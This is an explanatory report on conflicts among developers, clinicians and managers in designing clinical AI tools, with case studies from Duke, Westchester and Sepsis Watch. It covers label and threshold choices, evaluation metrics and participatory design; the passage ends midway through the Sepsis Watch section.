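# Designing medical AI with clinicians: how developers, clinicians and hospital managers disagree, and how they work it out

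## The people who build clinical AI and the goals they set for it

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patient data to help with the work of hospitals and clinics. Much of it is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians a prediction, warning or recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to them. Examples include a tool at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina for patients with a possible heart attack, and programs that mark suspicious patches on chest X-rays. Most such tools now use machine learning, in which developers run a program over thousands of past cases until its predictions match the recorded results well. The cases usually come from the electronic health record, the hospital software that holds patient notes, test results and orders.

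The US federal office for health technology, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. People in a hospital often disagree about what such a tool is for, and its developers may have a different view from any of them.

### Who takes part

A tool usually starts with a sponsor, the manager or department that requests and pays for it. The sponsor can stop the project and answers to superiors for things like costs, waiting times and free beds.

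Developers build the model, either inside the hospital or at an outside company. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 80% use models from their health record vendor, 52% use other companies' models and 50% use their own, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* An in-house team can meet with one ward's staff and change the tool the following week, while a vendor needs a product that suits hundreds of wards. Hospitals that build their own models are more likely to check them for accuracy and bias on local patients, according to a MedTech Dive report on a study of 2023 data.

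Developers are rewarded for different things. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who had run AI projects with outside participants. Those in companies described targets set by management, and academics described incentives to publish quickly, win grants and get tenure. An expert interviewed for *Integrating ethics in AI development* thought private companies' motives conflict with hospital protocols, which aim at patients' health. This view is somewhat generous to hospitals, since they also have budgets to manage.

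The end user is the person who must act on the tool's output during work, and this is often not the sponsor. Doctors decide on diagnosis and treatment and answer for those decisions. Nurses do much of the work that follows, so a badly timed alert disrupts their work. Clerks manage bookings and bed lists. IT staff control the link between the tool and the health record and are called when it breaks. Patients have the most at stake but the least control. De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Is in the Room?* that engineers, researchers and institutions have shaped AI that records video and sound in children's emergency care, while the clinicians, parents and children on the recordings have had little part in shaping it.

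A framework called EURAID (European Responsible AI Development), for tools that hospitals build themselves, gives most of these people formal roles. A mostly German group from hospitals, universities, a trade union, a health insurer and the federal health ministry set it out in *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* (2026). The management board sets strategy and invests. Employee representatives defend working conditions, workload and job security. Clinical experts define the medical purpose, users report whether the tool fits their daily work, and quality managers monitor safety. One person, the "AI-system owner", leads the team and is accountable for the system's performance. The framework does not give everyone an equal say. The group argues that promising one would disillusion people and slow the work, and wants each party to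 know how much influence it has.

### Where a goal enters a tool

An objective is what a tool is built to achieve or is judged by, such as fewer deaths, shorter stays or higher accuracy. It is rarely set all at once. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) traces ethical choices through a whole project, from selecting a problem to the period after launch. In any such project, the choices of problem, label, threshold and measure of success do most to determine whose objective the tool serves.

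In a hypothetical hospital with 200 inpatients, a manager wants a tool that predicts each afternoon who can go home the next day, because emergency patients are waiting in corridors for beds. A nurse who could choose only one prediction might prefer to know who will fall or get worse overnight. A developer may side with the manager for convenience, since the hospital records when each patient leaves and so already has tens of thousands of past cases to train the tool on.

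Money also influences this choice. In the ASTP figures, predicting inpatients' risks was still the most common use of predictive AI, but billing and scheduling grew fastest. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals using it for billing rose by 25 percentage points, and for scheduling by 16. In the NEJM AI podcast episode *What Values are in AI?* (2025), Isaac Kohane, a Harvard physician and informatician, said reimbursement explains where AI spreads fastest.

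Next the developer needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. A model trained on the obvious label, "left the hospital the next day", will reproduce the hospital's old delays and mistakes. Some patients in the records were well on Monday but stayed until Thursday because nobody had found them a place in a care home, and others left on Monday and came back on Wednesday. The nurse would prefer "fit to leave, and still at home a month later", which requires someone to read charts and track readmissions. The manager wants to know how many beds will be empty, and may be content with actual departures.

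*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes this gap between the outcome experts care about and the one in the data as a form of bias, and it can do harm. *Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) cites a well-known case, in which Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a commercial algorithm for selecting at-risk patients was biased against Black patients because it focused on cost. An algorithm that uses spending to measure illness will rate a patient as healthy if the health system has spent little on them, whatever the reason.

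The finished model gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and the tool flags any patient whose score is above the threshold. Suppose 40 of the 200 patients will in fact go home tomorrow.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, goes home | 20 | 36 |
| Flagged, stays | 5 | 36 |
| Not flagged, goes home | 20 | 4 |
| Not flagged, stays | 155 | 124 |
| Sensitivity | 20 of 40 (50%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
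| Positive predictive value | 20 of 25 (80%) | 36 of 72 (50%) |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags. Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are true cases. Lowering a model's threshold raises sensitivity but usually reduces positive predictive value.

If a nurse spends half an hour on each flagged patient, arranging medicines, transport and a call to the family, a threshold of 0.7 means staff waste two and a half hours a day on patients who then stay. At 0.3 they waste 18 hours, but the manager gets 16 more departures ready in advance. Staff who see too many false flags also start to dismiss the correct ones, which is known as alert fatigue.

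A little algebra shows what the two of them disagree about. Let *b* be the benefit of a correct flag, *c* the cost of a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the patient goes home. Flagging pays when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as saying that *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If the scores are honest probabilities, a threshold of 0.3 suits someone for whom a correct flag is worth about 2.3 times what a wrong one costs. A threshold of 0.7 suits someone for whom it is worth less than half the cost. More data can improve the estimate of *p*. It cannot settle *b* and *c*, and in this hospital the benefit shows up in the manager's figures and the cost on the nurse's shift. (On a ward where late notice is what ruins the evening, the nurse might well want the lower threshold.)

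Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, connect this to medical decision analysis, a method from the 1950s that separates the chance of an outcome from the value people put on it. That value, expressed as a number, is called a utility, and they list "the fundamental incompatibility of utilities from competing parties" among the method's lessons. Their example is a short but healthy 14-year-old boy who might take growth hormone. He may think two extra centimetres of height are worth years of injections, while his doctor, the insurer and the drug maker may each weigh the treatment differently.

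Developers, managers and nurses may also use different measures to judge whether the tool works. A developer might report accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, which is 87.5% at the higher threshold and 80% at the lower one. A tool that never flagged anybody would also score 80%, since 160 of the 200 patients stay. Developers often prefer the AUROC, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient who leaves above a random patient who stays. It is a fairer test of the model, but it doesn't depend on the threshold, so a developer can publish an excellent figure without addressing the argument between manager and nurse. The manager would look at the average length of stay. The nurse would count overtime and patients who came back, and returns can go up even as stays get shorter.

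Researchers increasingly criticise the habit of choosing metrics because they are familiar. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* calls it a "fundamental misalignment" that studies apply popular metrics by routine instead of fitting them to the problem. Participants in the workshop behind *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) wanted separate measures for predictive accuracy, clinical usefulness and actual impact. One obstacle is that quality of life, or the risk of a stroke or an amputation, is harder to measure and needs longer trials. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this fits poorly with the usual cycle of AI development.

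All four choices also arise in formulas much simpler than AI. Yu and colleagues give the example of the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Its developers chose to make it match a laboratory measurement as accurately as possible, and doctors use cut-offs on the result to decide who is eligible for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the equation for whether a patient was Black, because this improved accuracy. Major hospitals began objecting in 2020, partly because the adjustment could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended a version without race that balanced accuracy against equity.

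The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports that Kohane and others have proposed labels showing whether a tool leans towards values such as saving costs, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. No empirical data existed to fill in such a label when Basu (2026) took up the idea in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*.

### The same disagreements before machine learning

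Ash, Sittig and colleagues (2015), in *Multiple perspectives on clinical decision support*, studied ten hospitals and clinic groups and five software companies in the United States between December 2007 and May 2011. They held 206 interviews and watched staff at work for 268 hours. Decision support in those years mostly meant reminders, drug alerts, reference material and standard sets of orders.

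Everybody agreed that the software should fit the workflow, the order in which staff do their tasks and hand them to one another, but they agreed much less on how to achieve this. Clinical staff complained constantly that the products were hard to use and that vendors' employees knew too little about health care. Vendors complained that hospitals would not pay for training. A vendor's "customer" might be a health system, its IT department, a clinician or another vendor, and these customers did not always want the same things. Some vendor employees worked inside a hospital and felt torn between the hospital and the vendor.

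One vendor's representative said that "the bulk of" the decision support customers wanted "supports making sure they get paid." Vendors said customers were not clamouring for products that only improved quality or safety. Measuring success was also difficult. Staff at one site struggled to access their own data because the vendor kept it in a proprietary format, and others suspected that their vendor preferred to sell them the reports.

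Fifteen organisations are too few to represent a whole industry, and the researchers interviewed no patients. Still, people were already having these disagreements over pop-up reminders, so it is hard to blame machine learning for them.

### Kinds of participation, and where the idea came from

When the people around a tool want different things, one remedy is to involve more of them in its design. How much influence this gives them can vary widely. In consultation, developers ask people for their preferences and then make the decisions. In user-centred design, developers study what users need and test designs on them, but still make the design decisions. Participatory design directly involves people without technical training in designing the tool, and aims to challenge the balance of power between them and the designers. In co-design, future users help decide what a tool is for and how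 it works. It is similar to participatory design but usually doesn't aim to challenge that balance of power.

For the discharge tool, consultation might be a survey about the screen layout. In user-centred design, a developer would join the afternoon round with a prototype. In participatory design, the nurses could argue about the threshold, the label and whether the hospital should build the tool at all.

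AI projects that describe themselves as participatory rarely let participants help decide what the system is for. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 such published projects, from health care and many other fields. All 80 let participants shape the user interface, but only eight involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose. Only eight let them influence the type of model, its inputs, its mathematical objective or its thresholds, and none let them rule out AI.

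The Scandinavian projects that started participatory design in the 1970s had larger ambitions. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, trace them to a 1970 resolution of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union. The union feared for its members' position as computers entered the factories, and from 1971 to 1973 it ran a project with researchers that produced textbooks, training courses and technology agreements with employers. A 1977 Norwegian law then gave workers a right to information about the systems used to plan their work, and stressed their participation in designing them. The Swedish project DEMOS went further. It assumed that no design process could remove the conflict between workers and employers, so it proposed that unions negotiate over new computers much as they did over other working conditions.

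Researchers at the time gave three reasons for involving users: better knowledge to build on, less resistance to change, and democracy at work. Any software company might accept the first two, but the third was distinctively Scandinavian. In *Scandinavian Approaches to Participatory Design*, Gregory (2003) adds two more features of the tradition, discussing values openly and treating conflict as a resource for design.

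Nursing became part of this history with the Florence project of 1984 to 1987, in which Norwegian researchers built computer systems around nurses' own language and skills. The hospital kept using the pilot system after the project formally ended. But the researchers found that they could not design for nurses alone and had to involve the doctors and nursing assistants who worked on the same wards. A system's users may be several groups with competing interests. This problem was worse in UTOPIA, a newspaper project that strengthened the graphical workers whose union took part, arguably at the expense of the typists, who were mostly women.

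Bjerknes and Bratteteig judged that user participation had done only a limited amount for democracy at work. As projects moved from national bargaining into single workplaces, responsibility for fairness shifted from unions and laws to individual developers' consciences. It also remained very difficult to introduce technology against management's will. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) want to revive the tradition for AI. They concede that no community process can match the capital behind the largest general-purpose models, so they focus on the tools people build on top of those models.

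German law still gives employee representatives a right of co-determination, meaning a share in the decision, when an employer adopts a system that monitors behaviour or performance. EURAID goes beyond what the regulations on AI design require and calls for the board, employee representatives, quality managers and the system owner's team to agree on goals before development begins. It also describes three tools that a German research project developed in-house: one for discharge letters, a bedside voice assistant, and one that warns of falls and pressure ulcers. The parties listed for each tool include the management board, developers, IT specialists, clinical experts and users, but none of the lists includes employee representatives.

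## Prediction tools at Duke and Westchester: who benefits and who does the work

### The heart attack alert

Leaders of the intensive care unit (ICU) at Duke University Hospital asked for the heart attack tool because they wanted to prevent overcrowding in their unit. But it would have to be used by emergency doctors, who decide with the cardiologist on call where a new patient goes.

The tool was for patients with a non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction (NSTEMI), a heart attack without the best-known warning pattern on a heart tracing. Many of these patients are stable when they arrive. About 40% of stable NSTEMI patients in the United States go to intensive care, according to *Electronic Health Record Integration of Predictive Analytics to Select High-Risk Stable Patients* (Kansal, Green and colleagues, 2021). Those who go are about as ill as those who don't, so the choice seems to depend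 mostly on hospital policy and local doctors' preferences.

Doctors can send patients to intensive care who don't need it, or send patients to a ward who do. According to the study's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Risk-score Based ICU Triage*, intensive care costs far more than other wards and exposes patients to delirium, noise and medication errors. But about 15% of these initially stable patients get worse in hospital and need intensive care. Across a range of conditions, patients do better if they go straight to intensive care than if a ward transfers them later.

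A team of cardiologists, data scientists, computer scientists and project managers worked on the tool for a year. Kellogg, Sendak and Balu (2022), who described the project in MIT Sloan Management Review, mention no emergency doctors on the team. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the in-house group that developed the tool, says it created the alert "working with ED [emergency department] physicians". Both accounts could be true if a few emergency doctors advised on the design and most of their colleagues were not involved.

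The alert appeared whenever an emergency patient's blood test showed raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The doctor could hide it for a while, cancel it permanently if the main problem did not look like an NSTEMI, or ask for a risk score. The score used a nine-item points formula, much simpler than most machine learning. The software filled in five items and the doctor had to enter the other four. If the predicted risk of a serious complication, such as death, cardiac arrest or a stroke, reached 10%, the tool recommended intensive care. Below that, it recommended another ward and could add text to the patient's record explaining why.

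The institute chose the cut-off with cardiology leaders. By the same calculation as in the discharge example, a 10% cut-off suits someone who considers the benefit of a justified ICU admission nine times as large as the harm of an unnecessary one. An emergency doctor who expects to be blamed when a patient collapses on an ordinary ward might put that ratio higher.

The launch had failed within three weeks. One emergency doctor said, "we don't need a tool to tell us how to do our job." Doctors objected to entering data in a system outside their usual workflow and resented outsiders who seemed to know little about emergency work.

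The alert still stayed on for a year. Kansal, Fanaroff and colleagues (2020) counted how doctors responded to it between August 2017 and August 2018, in a conference abstract that preceded the journal paper of the same title. The table divides their counts by the patient's final diagnosis. Some of its figures come from subtraction, which assumes that each alert concerned a different patient.

| Doctor's response | All alerts | Patient had an NSTEMI | Patient did not |
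|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the alert | 561 | 62 | 499 |
| Hid it until the patient left | 230 | 16 | 214 |
| Asked for a score | 181 | 57 | 124 |
| Total | 972 | 135 | 837 |

Only about one alert in seven concerned the kind of patient the tool was meant for. When doctors did ask for a score, they got one 146 times out of 181.

In the year before the alert, 37.5% of NSTEMI patients went straight to intensive care, compared with 32.6% in the year after, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.32). Length of stay, later transfers to intensive care and deaths in hospital did not change significantly either. With 253 patients in the first year and 190 in the second, the study could have detected only a fairly large effect. Doctors asked for a score for at most 57 of those 190 patients. The results therefore show that the alert failed to change practice, but provide little evidence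 about whether its advice was good.

### Three conflicts of interest

Kellogg is a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an ethnographer, a researcher who studies people by spending long periods among them. Sendak and Balu worked at the Duke institute. Kellogg, Sendak and Balu conclude from 15 decision support tools developed at Duke over five years that end users resist such tools because of three conflicts of interest.

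One disagreement is over who benefits. Emergency doctors were to use the heart attack tool, but it would free up beds in the ICU without improving the doctors' own shifts.

Another disagreement is over labour. Entering the four items was the visible part of the work. Before launch, somebody also has to reconcile data that departments record differently, check the model's output against real cases and explain how clinicians actually make the decision. Developers usually ask the end users to do this. Emergency doctors at Duke did not want to give their time to a tool that would help a different department.

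The last conflict is over autonomy. Managers could always write a protocol, but the doctor at the bedside decided how it applied to a particular patient. With the alert in place, senior managers and ICU clinicians, who had not seen the patient, could look up what the tool had recommended and whether the emergency doctor had followed it. If a doctor overrode the tool and turned out to be wrong, there would be a record of the override.

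Project leaders often miss this because the managers or departments that stand to gain are the ones who approach the developers and provide the resources. The developers then come to think of them as the customer. The vendors whom Ash and colleagues interviewed a decade earlier also had trouble working out who their customer was.

The three conflicts fit the heart attack case well, but the evidence for them has limits. Two of the three authors worked for the group that builds Duke's tools, and the study concentrated on tools the hospital had managed to introduce. To their credit, Sendak and Balu also co-wrote both publications that reported the alert's failure in numbers. Still, a sample made up mainly of successes would not show whether a hospital could apply every remedy in the article and fail anyway.

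The article also measures success by whether people use the tool. "The best AI tools in the world mean nothing if they aren't accepted," the authors write. Acceptance is necessary, but an accepted tool can still do nothing for patients. In one of the article's examples from outside medicine, fashion buyers at a retailer rejected a tool that advised them on what to stock, so the developers built one for marking down unsold clothes instead. People used it, but it was worth much less to the company. A hospital that focused on acceptance might similarly automate something harmless and leave a dangerous decision alone because the people responsible for it object.

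Duke researchers are still studying why staff take up such tools. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes their plan to do this with hospital staff at a single site.

### Whether the emergency doctors were right

The doctors may have had good reason to refuse, though the article treats their refusal as a problem to overcome. Most of the alerts were for patients with some other condition, and according to the registry entry, nobody had yet validated the score prospectively (on new patients as they came in). MDCalc's *ACTION ICU Score for Intensive Care in NSTEMI*, an online version of the same calculator, carries a warning that it is not externally validated.

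The score's AUROC was 0.72, so it would rank a patient who deteriorates above one who does not 72% of the time. The score is useful but far from decisive, and a patient just under the cut-off still had a nearly one in ten chance of a serious complication. The registry entry supports a much weaker claim than the article's summary of the research, which was that patients with this type of heart attack did not require the ICU.

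The objective also deserved some suspicion. The article gives better care and lower costs as joint aims, but the registry entry lists hospital cost in dollars as the main outcome and deaths and complications as secondary outcomes.

But doctors in general had not been sorting these patients well. If ICU patients across the country are no sicker than the rest, clinical judgment does not work as well as its defenders say. Duke's emergency doctors also cancelled the alert for 62 patients who turned out to have an NSTEMI, which the researchers call inappropriate. Some of those diagnoses may have been unclear in the first hours, but cancelling was also the quickest way to dismiss the alert permanently. The doctors were probably right to reject this alert, but they may still have needed help sorting these patients.

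Kansal and colleagues concluded that such a tool may need to calculate its score without input from the doctor. Emergency doctors would then have no typing to do, but the change would not give them any benefit, and their colleagues could still see who had overridden the tool.

### Lung clots: giving the emergency doctors something back

Duke's next example began similarly, with cardiologists asking for a tool to find patients with a low-risk pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) so that they could go home with treatment instead of occupying an expensive hospital bed. Emergency doctors were again the end users.

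This time the team went to the emergency doctors immediately and asked what made patients with low-risk clots difficult. The doctors struggled to get these patients ready to leave quickly and to be sure that somebody would see them afterwards. A tool that only identified more low-risk patients would have made this worse, because each one would need an appointment that was hard to get. The team therefore worked to make follow-up clinic appointments easy to arrange. It also persuaded hospital leaders to expand their measures of emergency doctors' performance, which had covered common, acute problems, to include how well doctors identified low-risk clots and sent the patients to the right place.

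The appointments solved a problem that the doctors had raised, whereas the new measure aligned the doctors' incentives with what the cardiologists wanted. The measure was closer to a decision in the sponsor's favour than to a compromise. It may still have been fair, since the doctors got something in return, but the article does not report what they thought of it.

The software was also less of a burden. *Development and Validation of a Natural Language Processing Model* (Amin, Weissler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that reads the radiologist's preliminary report on a chest scan and detects whether it mentions a clot. The software then uses details from the patient's health record to calculate a standard severity score. In tests on past reports, the model found 86% to 87% of clots and correctly ruled out a clot in 99% of patients without one. At the rate of clots in those records,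 roughly nine in ten of its positive results would be correct, compared with one in seven for the heart attack alert.

The same study helps to explain why the old performance measures left out these patients. Of 12,183 scans at three hospitals over 31 months, 10.5% showed a clot, and 22.2% of the patients with clots were low-risk. Doctors admitted 74.3% of the low-risk group, which is about 210 admissions, or seven a month across three emergency departments. A doctor might go months without seeing such a patient, so the hospital would notice the savings but the doctor hardly would.

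The study tested the model's accuracy but did not measure what happened once doctors used it. The best evidence on that question comes from *Increasing Safe Outpatient Management of Emergency Department Patients With Pulmonary Embolism* (Vinson and colleagues, 2018), a controlled trial of a similar tool at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California. Ten emergency departments received the tool and 11 did not. According to a summary by the physician Bordin-Wosk, the share of patients who went straight home rose from 17.4% to 28% in the departments with the tool, with no increase in deaths, major bleeding, new clots or return visits. The other departments showed no change.

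The trial did not isolate the effect of the software. NEJM Journal Watch points out that the researchers chose departments with a doctor willing to champion the project, and added teaching, incentives and personal feedback. *Sustainability of a Clinical Decision Support Intervention for Outpatient Care for Emergency Department Patients* explains that Kaiser patients already had ready access to medicines and prompt follow-up. The result therefore supports the Duke team's view that appointments and incentives matter, but does not show how much the prediction would achieve without them.

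Automating data entry creates the new job of noticing when the record is wrong. *Performance of an Electronic Health Record–Based Automated Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index Score Calculator* (Joyce, McMullen and colleagues, 2025) tested an automatic version of a related score on 500 emergency patients at the University of Michigan. The calculator put 477 of them in the correct group, high-risk or low-risk. Of the 23 errors, 15 labelled a high-risk patient low-risk, which is the more dangerous mistake. Most errors in the score came from missing or outdated medical histories, especially a history of cancer, and the score was less reliable for people new to the hospital. A doctor who enters the items by hand has a chance to ask the patient about them.

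### Kidney disease: paying somebody else to read the alerts

In Duke's kidney disease project, specialists again stood to benefit from a tool that other doctors would use. Nephrologists (kidney specialists) wanted to identify patients before their kidneys failed, but the end users were primary care doctors, who see these patients years earlier, when the disease usually causes no symptoms.

Data from health records and insurance claims contradicted each other, and the team asked the nephrologists, but not the primary care doctors, to help resolve this. It did consult the primary care doctors on the cut-offs, which they found hard to choose. Because a score means little by itself, the team made interactive charts showing what percentage of patients with a given score had developed the disease. A doctor may not know whether 0.3 is a high score but still have a firm opinion about whether to follow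 up a group in which three in ten patients will become ill. The users then set the cut-offs for high and medium risk themselves. In the heart attack project, cardiology leaders had helped to set the cut-off for a different department.

Primary care doctors already received so many automatic warnings that they suffered from alert fatigue, so Duke created a new clinical post. The person in that post monitored more than 50,000 adults remotely, read the chart of each patient the tool flagged, and wrote to the primary care doctor only if the risk looked real. If the doctor agreed, the patient got a referral to a nephrologist.

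In an earlier form of the programme, a team that included a nephrologist, a pharmacist and a care manager met to discuss the riskiest patients. Health Data Management's *Predictive modeling improves care, cuts costs for kidney patients* reports that the model flagged 1,100 of 46,000 older or disabled patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme, as having more than a 15% risk of kidney failure within five years. More than half of them dropped out for reasons such as having moved away, which left the team 413 patients to discuss, fewer than 1% of the original group.

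The hospital had to pay someone in the new post to do the work, and it had a financial reason to do so. Dialysis is expensive, and the programme served patients of Duke Connected Care, an organisation responsible for both the cost and the quality of their care. A hospital that earns money from each dialysis session and bears none of the cost might not have created the job.

The article advises developers to spare end users as much work as possible and also to involve them from the first day, and there is some tension between the two. The people who clean the data and check the cases influence what the model learns, so if the nephrologists do all of that work, the tool will tend to reflect their idea of who needs attention. The charts are a good answer to this, since they let primary care doctors make a real decision without taking much of their time.

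It is harder to tell whether the programme helped patients. Balu told Health Data Management that early specialist care could postpone dialysis by years, but the article gives no comparison group. Duke Health's *Population Health Management Program Helps Improve Kidney Care* says that up to a third of referred patients never see the specialist, which is one reason Duke also offered primary care doctors electronic advice from nephrologists.

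*Electronic Health Record Population Health Management for Chronic Kidney Disease Care*, by Jhamb, Weltman and colleagues (2024), describes a randomised trial of a similar programme in Pittsburgh, with 1,596 high-risk patients who were not seeing a nephrologist. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that care improved on some measures but the disease progressed just as fast, perhaps because the trial coincided with the pandemic. The Pittsburgh programme was not the same as Duke's, and a few years may be too short to see an effect on such a slow disease. Still, a team can settle who does the work and get doctors to cooperate without improving patients' kidney health.

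### Westchester: beds and readmissions

Kellogg also took part in a study of two tools at the Westchester Medical Center Health Network in New York State. One predicted how many beds would be available in intensive care and other units. The other identified patients likely to return to hospital soon after discharge. *Enhancing the Value to Users of Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Singer, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) draws on 37 interviews and describes joint development in four phases. In each phase, developers and users have repeated exchanges that change both the tool and the users' work.

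In the phase called "iterative solution coidentification", developers and users work out together what problem to solve and what kind of tool might solve it. Duke's lung clot team was doing this when it asked emergency doctors what made low-risk patients difficult, and learned that a prediction would be of little use without an appointment.

In the next stage, "iterative coengagement", both sides put work into building the tool. The bed tool drew on several data sources that defined an available bed differently. Brown says in *For successful machine learning tools, talk with end users*, an article from MIT's management school, that developers had to agree with users on which measure the tool was using and get units to report in the same way. This choice of label matters in practice. A bed might count as available when the patient has left, when a cleaner has finished with it, or when a nurse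 is free to look after the next patient. A manager looking at a capacity chart and a nurse in charge of a ward could easily choose different definitions.

In "iterative coapplication", people use the tool in real work and compare its results with their own judgment. Care managers, who plan patients' care after they leave hospital, did this with the readmission tool. They noticed patients whom they considered high-risk but the model had not flagged. The care managers had information the model lacked, such as whether a patient lived alone or had no car. A patient with nobody at home and no way to reach a clinic may well be readmitted, even if their blood tests look fine.

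"Iterative corefinement" is the continuing repair that follows. The facts about cars and living alone were in free-text notes, and the developers could not add them to the model. Instead, they built a dashboard that displayed such information next to the risk score and left the care manager to combine the two. The bed tool also changed over time, as its developers identified a single key user and adapted it to her needs and workflow.

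The dashboard was a sensible solution, but it did not correct the score. A patient who lived alone would still get a score that was too low, and a care manager in a hurry might sort the list by score and never reach the patient's name. Building the tool around one key user makes disagreements easier to settle, because only one person has to be satisfied, but the tool may suit her successor less well and other people on the wards not at all.

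After the hospital adopted the bed tool, managers reported better capacity and shorter waits, according to Brown. Both the measures and the reports come from the tool's sponsor. Singer and colleagues say only that organisations which expect this kind of collaboration "may have more success". That caution is appropriate because both tools went into operation in the same health system, so the study had no failed project to compare them with, and one of its four authors worked at Westchester. The four phases describe the two projects well, but the study does not yet show that a project without them would have gone worse, although the heart attack alert suggests that it might have.

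### What changes with generative AI

The tools at Duke and Westchester were predictive, meaning they estimated the chance of a particular event. Generative AI produces text and other content, and can also take in the free-text notes that Westchester's developers couldn't use. *Kate Kellogg PhD ’05*, a 2026 profile by Baskin, describes a generative system that Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, built with researchers at ten institutions. The system searches the long notes on cancer patients receiving immunotherapy for severe side effects that a busy doctor might miss. The developers made it highlight the passages behind each warning, because clinicians often resist a system when they can't tell where its output comes from.

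Kellogg thinks the fluency of generative tools is a different danger. "AI sounds so good, even when it's wrong," she told Baskin, and beginners find such errors especially hard to detect. The emergency doctors at Duke trusted their tool too little to enter four items, but Kellogg also worries that clinicians will trust a good generative system too much and stop checking it.

One health system she has studied does not leave this to individual clinicians. Its developers score each proposed project for technical, operational, financial and regulatory risk before they build anything. Clinicians in one department wanted to use generative AI to translate patient consent forms into several languages. The developers judged the technical risk too high because the models available at the time could miss nuances and expose the hospital to legal liability. Here the end users wanted the tool and the developers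 refused, the reverse of what happened with the heart attack alert. The refusal had a drawback if patients kept signing forms in a language they read badly, and Baskin does not say what the department did instead.

For tools that do go ahead, one safeguard Kellogg mentions is to ask doctors for their own assessment before they see the AI's recommendation. This protects their judgment but gives them an extra step for every patient, including the many for whom the recommendation would have been correct.

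## Sepsis Watch: designing an alert with emergency staff

In November 2018, three months after Duke's researchers stopped counting responses to the heart attack alert, the same emergency department started using another prediction tool, Sepsis Watch. It identifies patients who have or may soon develop sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can make the organs fail. The doctor gets a phone call from a nurse instead of a pop-up. Duke kept this tool and in June 2019 extended it to the emergency departments of its two other hospitals.

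### A disease without an agreed definition

Sepsis is the leading cause of death among patients in American hospitals. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, report that about one in five patients admitted to Duke's main hospital develops sepsis, and about one in ten of those dies there. Their team built Sepsis Watch and produced most of the published evidence about it.

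No single test confirms sepsis. A laboratory can test a blood sample for bacteria, but it updates the result only after 24 and 48 hours, and a patient can deteriorate much faster than that. In *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, the anthropologist Elish (2018) quotes an emergency doctor who compared sepsis with a broken bone, which an X-ray can show. With sepsis, a doctor may have little more to offer than "I just know".

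Experts also disagree about which patients have sepsis. An older definition is based on signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as fever and a fast pulse, and the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) still used it when Duke built its tool. A 2016 definition, Sepsis-3, is based on organ failure, and critics say using it means recognising sepsis late. Becker's Hospital Review's *How Novant cut sepsis mortality in half* reports that insurers increasingly favour Sepsis-3. Novant Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has kept an older, symptom-based definition and largely credits it for a fall of more than 50% in sepsis mortality since 2021. That figure may overstate the number of lives saved, because a hospital that looks harder for sepsis also finds milder cases, which lower the death rate.

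Duke's developers had to choose one definition of sepsis as their label. In *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) counted a patient as a case once the record showed at least two signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture and at least one sign of organ failure. This was close to the CMS definition, which was sensible because CMS would judge the hospital. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect an infection, so the label also depended on their suspicion, and a patient could not count as a case if nobody suspected an infection.

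CMS judges hospitals on a measure called SEP-1, which they have had to report since 2015. It covers a "bundle" of recommended steps that staff should complete within three or six hours. The steps include giving antibiotics, taking blood cultures and testing for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. Hospital staff check randomly selected charts by hand, and CMS publishes the results. Each review has 63 steps, according to HospiMedica's *AI System Enables Real-Time Sepsis Quality Assessment and Improves Adherence*. A hospital can score well on SEP-1 without its patients surviving more often.

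Duke performed poorly at treating sepsis promptly. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) reports on 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department between March and August 2018. Within three hours, staff had taken blood cultures from 90% of them but had given antibiotics to only 62% and completed all three steps for 51%.

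### Looking beyond detection

A group of frontline clinicians proposed the project in October 2015, and it began in April 2016 with strong support from senior leaders. An emergency doctor told Elish that sepsis was always a priority because of the moral duty to save lives and "the brick and mortar bottom line". The team aimed to manage sepsis better, as measured by SEP-1, and not necessarily to reduce deaths. This aim was realistic, but it also meant that the project would succeed if it improved the number CMS used to judge the hospital.

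Duke had already tried an alert based on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a simple points score for identifying patients whose condition is getting worse. It showed pop-ups in the health record, more than 100 a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of them, according to Sendak and colleagues, and patients did no better. Elish reports that nurses dismissed 63.4%, though the two accounts may be counting different things.

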